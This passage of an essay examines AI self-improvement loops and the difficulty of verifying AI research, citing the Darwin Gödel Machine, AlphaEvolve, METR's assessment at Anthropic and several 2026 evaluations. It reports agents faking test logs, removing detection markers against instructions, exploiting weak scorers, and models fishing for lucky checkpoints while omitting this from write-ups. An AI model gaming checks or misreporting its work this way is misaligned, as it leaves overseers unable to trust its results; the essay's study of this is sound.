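Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept Schmidhuber's loop but replaced the proof with a test score, and called the result the *Darwin Gödel Machine*. It starts with one simple programming agent, which consists of a language model and some code that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. In each round, the system

- picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants
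- has that agent's code and failures examined for something to improve
- has the agent change its own code accordingly
- tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The archive keeps weak agents too, because a change that lowers the score can make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of a set of problems from SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents had improved their editing tools and started producing several solutions to choose from.

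Zhang and colleagues dealt with the regress as the online debate had suggested, by assuming that an agent that is better at programming is also better at changing its own program. Scores rose over many rounds, which supports this assumption, at least for a while. But the language model inside the agent never changed, so the system improved only the code around it.

The agents also showed how scores can mislead. One wrote a fake log of passing tests it had not run, and later treated the log as evidence that its change worked. Zhang and colleagues then tried using the same loop to reduce such false claims, which a program detected by looking for special markers in the agent's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers noticed because the archive recorded every change. A Gödel machine with the right axioms would have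 rejected that agent's change, but one whose goal was the score would have accepted it.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, applies a similar loop to any problem for which somebody can write a scoring program. The user supplies that program and a first attempt at a solution. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the attempt, the program runs and scores each result, and the best ones go into the prompts for the next round. Because scoring is automatic, the system can try a great many candidates without people having to judge them.

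AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. It also sped up part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this was a small case of an AI system helping to improve itself. DeepMind's researchers called such gains moderate and wrote that each round of this self-improvement took months. Scoring a piece of training software takes far less time than training and testing a new Gemini.

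When mathematicians later tried AlphaEvolve on dozens of problems, it sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring programs. For example, if a solution must be positive everywhere but the scoring program checks only certain points, AlphaEvolve can find a solution that is positive at those points and negative between them. The fix was to write a stricter scoring program, which requires someone to notice the problem and understand the mathematics.

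### Better on average and free of disasters

Both systems kept versions that scored better on average, which is fairly cheap to establish. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes 1,600 tasks per version, so comparing two versions would cost $32,000 if each task costs $10 to run.

Now suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that disasters, such as the new version deleting a customer's data, will happen less than once in 100,000 tasks. It would have to test the new version on about 300,000 tasks without a disaster, which would cost $3 million. It would then have to repeat the test for the next version.

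Small improvements can also take a lot of testing to detect. Halving the size of the improvement quadruples the number of tasks needed, so detecting a rise from 50% to 50.5% takes about 157,000 tasks for each version. A system that improves by tiny steps therefore has to combine many changes before testing them, or accept that it will often misjudge individual changes. As in the example with the 60% test, it can tolerate fairly frequent mistakes if they are small, but other changes cannot make up for a mistake that destroys something irreplaceable.

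### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It looked at internal test results, training records and surveys, and interviewed about 15 staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's main finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

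Much of the published evidence comes from an index that combines the models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

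*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes models from other companies. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, according to *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (Infobae, 2026), which would make any later pace look faster.

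Outsiders cannot settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence for METR's conclusions, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains. The company said the details could help other developers go faster.

Even the low estimates contradict the strongest form of Arbon's prediction. Anthropic has to test its new models, yet AI still sped up their development. But "well-specified" is an important qualification. METR's index measures tasks that are easy to verify, and according to Infobae, METR warns that the index may overstate the real improvement. Arbon's argument is weakest for these tasks, because a company can generate thousands of problems with known answers, train a model on them and score it automatically. The model's ability to do research that nobody can score might improve much more slowly.

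### Experiments are tests too

Testing could still be a large bottleneck even if the overall pace has doubled. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. Cotra divides AI progress into more computing power for training and better methods, which get more out of the same computing power. AI had sped up only the methods, so to double the overall pace, they would have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times as fast given the uncertainty.

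Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra used a simple model in which the two are equally important:

pace of new methods ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If the compute for experiments grows no faster than before, improving methods twice as fast requires four times (2²) as much labour, and improving them three times as fast requires nine times (3²) as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's final guess was about ten. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, 12, in informal polls, but Infobae reports that METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

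Researchers run experiments to find out whether an idea works, so a shortage of compute for experiments is a testing bottleneck of the kind Arbon had in mind. The bottleneck is already severe in Cotra's model, where the pace of finding better methods grows with the square root of research labour. Researchers who work ten times as fast find better methods only about three times as fast. But the model has no absolute limit on the pace, and a hundred times as much labour would make it ten times as fast.

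In other models, testing does limit the pace. If every idea takes a fixed amount of compute to test, extra labour eventually achieves nothing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this view, because progress sped up as labour increased, without faster growth in compute. He still considers it plausible that compute will become the limit later. Some methods may show their value only in very large training runs, and even clever researchers could not test those methods with little compute.

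Researchers can also get more from the same compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The AI system designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results. If it reached an expert's score with half the compute the expert used, it counted as twice as efficient. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

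Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If this continued for a year, a company could learn as much from one experiment as it now learns from 16. That is a long extrapolation from eight tasks, and the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months. TasteVal also supplies the problems and a score, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose a problem worth solving, or recognise a solution when there is no score.

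### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI ran a test closer to a whole research project, in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, tried to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently published but neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

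Neither method came close to matching the human one. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye adjusted for this, counted only the part of the improvement that the task allowed, and put the figure at 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported better results than this because they had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. Training involves randomness, so the best of ten runs will usually look better than a single run even if the method does nothing. If scores typically vary by one point from run to run, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable described the extra runs in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing,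 and Sol's write-up did not mention them.

A self-improving system that relied on such write-ups would accept useless changes as improvements. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of the models' research carefully, which reduces the value of having AI do it. But this particular trick is easy to block by running the finished method several times with new random numbers and reporting the average. That takes more computing time but no insight.

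Better verification alone would not have been enough, because some models failed to make a good idea work even when they already knew it. Newer models that had probably seen the published method during training did better but still did not match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results.

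### Judging research that has no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had to use human judges because their questions had no numerical answer. They gave AI agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' own authors, who graded the results, clearly rejected both. A second model, with different supporting software, failed in the same ways.

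This is early evidence from only two papers. The judges also had their own answers in mind and might have undervalued a different approach. But they were very well qualified, because they had already spent months on the same questions. Needing such judges makes the test hard to repeat for every new version of an AI system. AlphaEvolve can score a candidate as soon as the program has run, whereas Kirgis and colleagues needed a finished paper that was still secret and authors willing to read a rival version.

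AI judges would be much faster, but they have performed poorly in tests so far. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asks a model to choose the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with the paper's estimate of 77% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. In November, Sarah Wang tried newer models. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

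With 92 pairs, luck can easily move a score by ten percentage points, so even the 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing. The newer models may not really be worse, but they show no sign of the rapid improvement that the same companies' models have shown on tasks with clear answers. If a judge accepted and rejected proposals with 60% accuracy, and good and bad proposals mattered equally, its choices would help only if more than 40% of the proposals were good. With 77% accuracy, its choices would help if more than 23% were good.

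The experts' choices are also an imperfect standard, since they are predictions about research that nobody has done. A model's choices could differ from theirs and be right. Somebody would have to carry out the proposals to find out which ones work.

### What researchers still check at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar difference in everyday work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, where it is usually clear what has gone wrong, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The paper also estimates that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%.

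OpenAI warned that some of the rise may have come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers who learn what agents are good at will get a higher success rate from the same agents.

An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its work is quick enough to check. If a task takes a researcher three hours and the agent succeeds 46% of the time, delegating it saves 83 minutes on average before checking, so it is worthwhile if the researcher can tell in less time than that whether the agent succeeded. At a 25% success rate, the researcher has only 45 minutes. That is plenty for a task with good automatic tests, but even 83 minutes may not be enough for a long analysis that might contain a subtle mistake.

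Some of OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close review before anyone uses it on a larger scale. All the central ideas that the researchers named for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, came from people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some ideas came from conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. One idea came from a researcher but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. One researcher had no confidence that people would stay ahead in ideas for long.

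### Slower progress, or less assurance

Researchers who stress the limits of AI agents expect verification to slow progress wherever goals are vague or experiments are slow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary by the team behind the two rejected papers, argues that progress could slow even if agents acquire better judgement. Experiments in the real world take time, computing power is limited, and there may be other obstacles that nobody has noticed because they are not yet slowing progress. Davidson also worries about computing power, but he expects AI research to become two or three times faster even without a runaway acceleration.

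Cotra and Mowshowitz worry more that checking will fall behind as progress continues. On this view, verification limits how much people know about the systems they build without limiting how fast they build them. Cotra thinks the gains could compound quickly, and Mowshowitz sees no clear bottleneck. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident.

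These views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can choose which tests to wait for. A new model that does research faster on average is useful to its developers once they have confirmed that it does, which may take a few thousand tasks. Ruling out rare disasters takes far longer, but the company can use the model to build the next one before that testing is finished, unless a rule, a customer or its own caution makes it wait. Vague goals may well slow parts of the research, but the company can meanwhile improve everything it can score.

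People still disagree about how much AI can improve through work that can be scored. If progress in programming and mathematics also makes models better at choosing problems and judging ideas, the slow parts of research will soon speed up. The improvement on TasteVal supports this, but the results on TASTE do not. Both tests are small, and they measure different skills.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 455* that people at the leading AI companies increasingly use AI to write code, write tests and check code. Automating the checks removes some of the delay, but it doesn't necessarily ensure that the code is correct, because models make many of the same mistakes.

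Anthropic's safety policy gives an example of checking that fell behind. It sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. By Cotra's account, this threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report that covered the risks of such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected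 from future models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called in September for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. METR's assessment illustrates how far behind those measures can fall. It took 11 weeks, even with unusually good access and a lot of help from Anthropic's staff. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in about 22 weeks, so some of the findings described models it had already improved on.
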